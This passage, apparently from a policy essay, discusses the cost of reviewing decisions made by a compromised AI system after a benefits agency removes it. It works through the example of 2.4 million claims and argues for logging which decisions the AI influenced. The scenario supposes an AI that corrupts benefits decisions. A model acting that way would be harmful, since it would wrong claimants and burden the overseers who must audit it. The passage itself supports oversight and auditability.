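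Removing an AI also does not undo the work it has already done. Antivirus software mostly reads an agency's files, but an AI may have written some of them. Suppose a compromised system has helped to decide 200,000 benefits claims a month for a year. After the agency turns it off, staff may still need to review 2.4 million decisions. At 50 a day each, 500 clerks would take 96 working days. If the agency had recorded which claims the AI helped to decide and how much each was worth, the clerks could start with the largest and check a sample of the rest. Without that record, they would first have to work out which decisions the AI had influenced.
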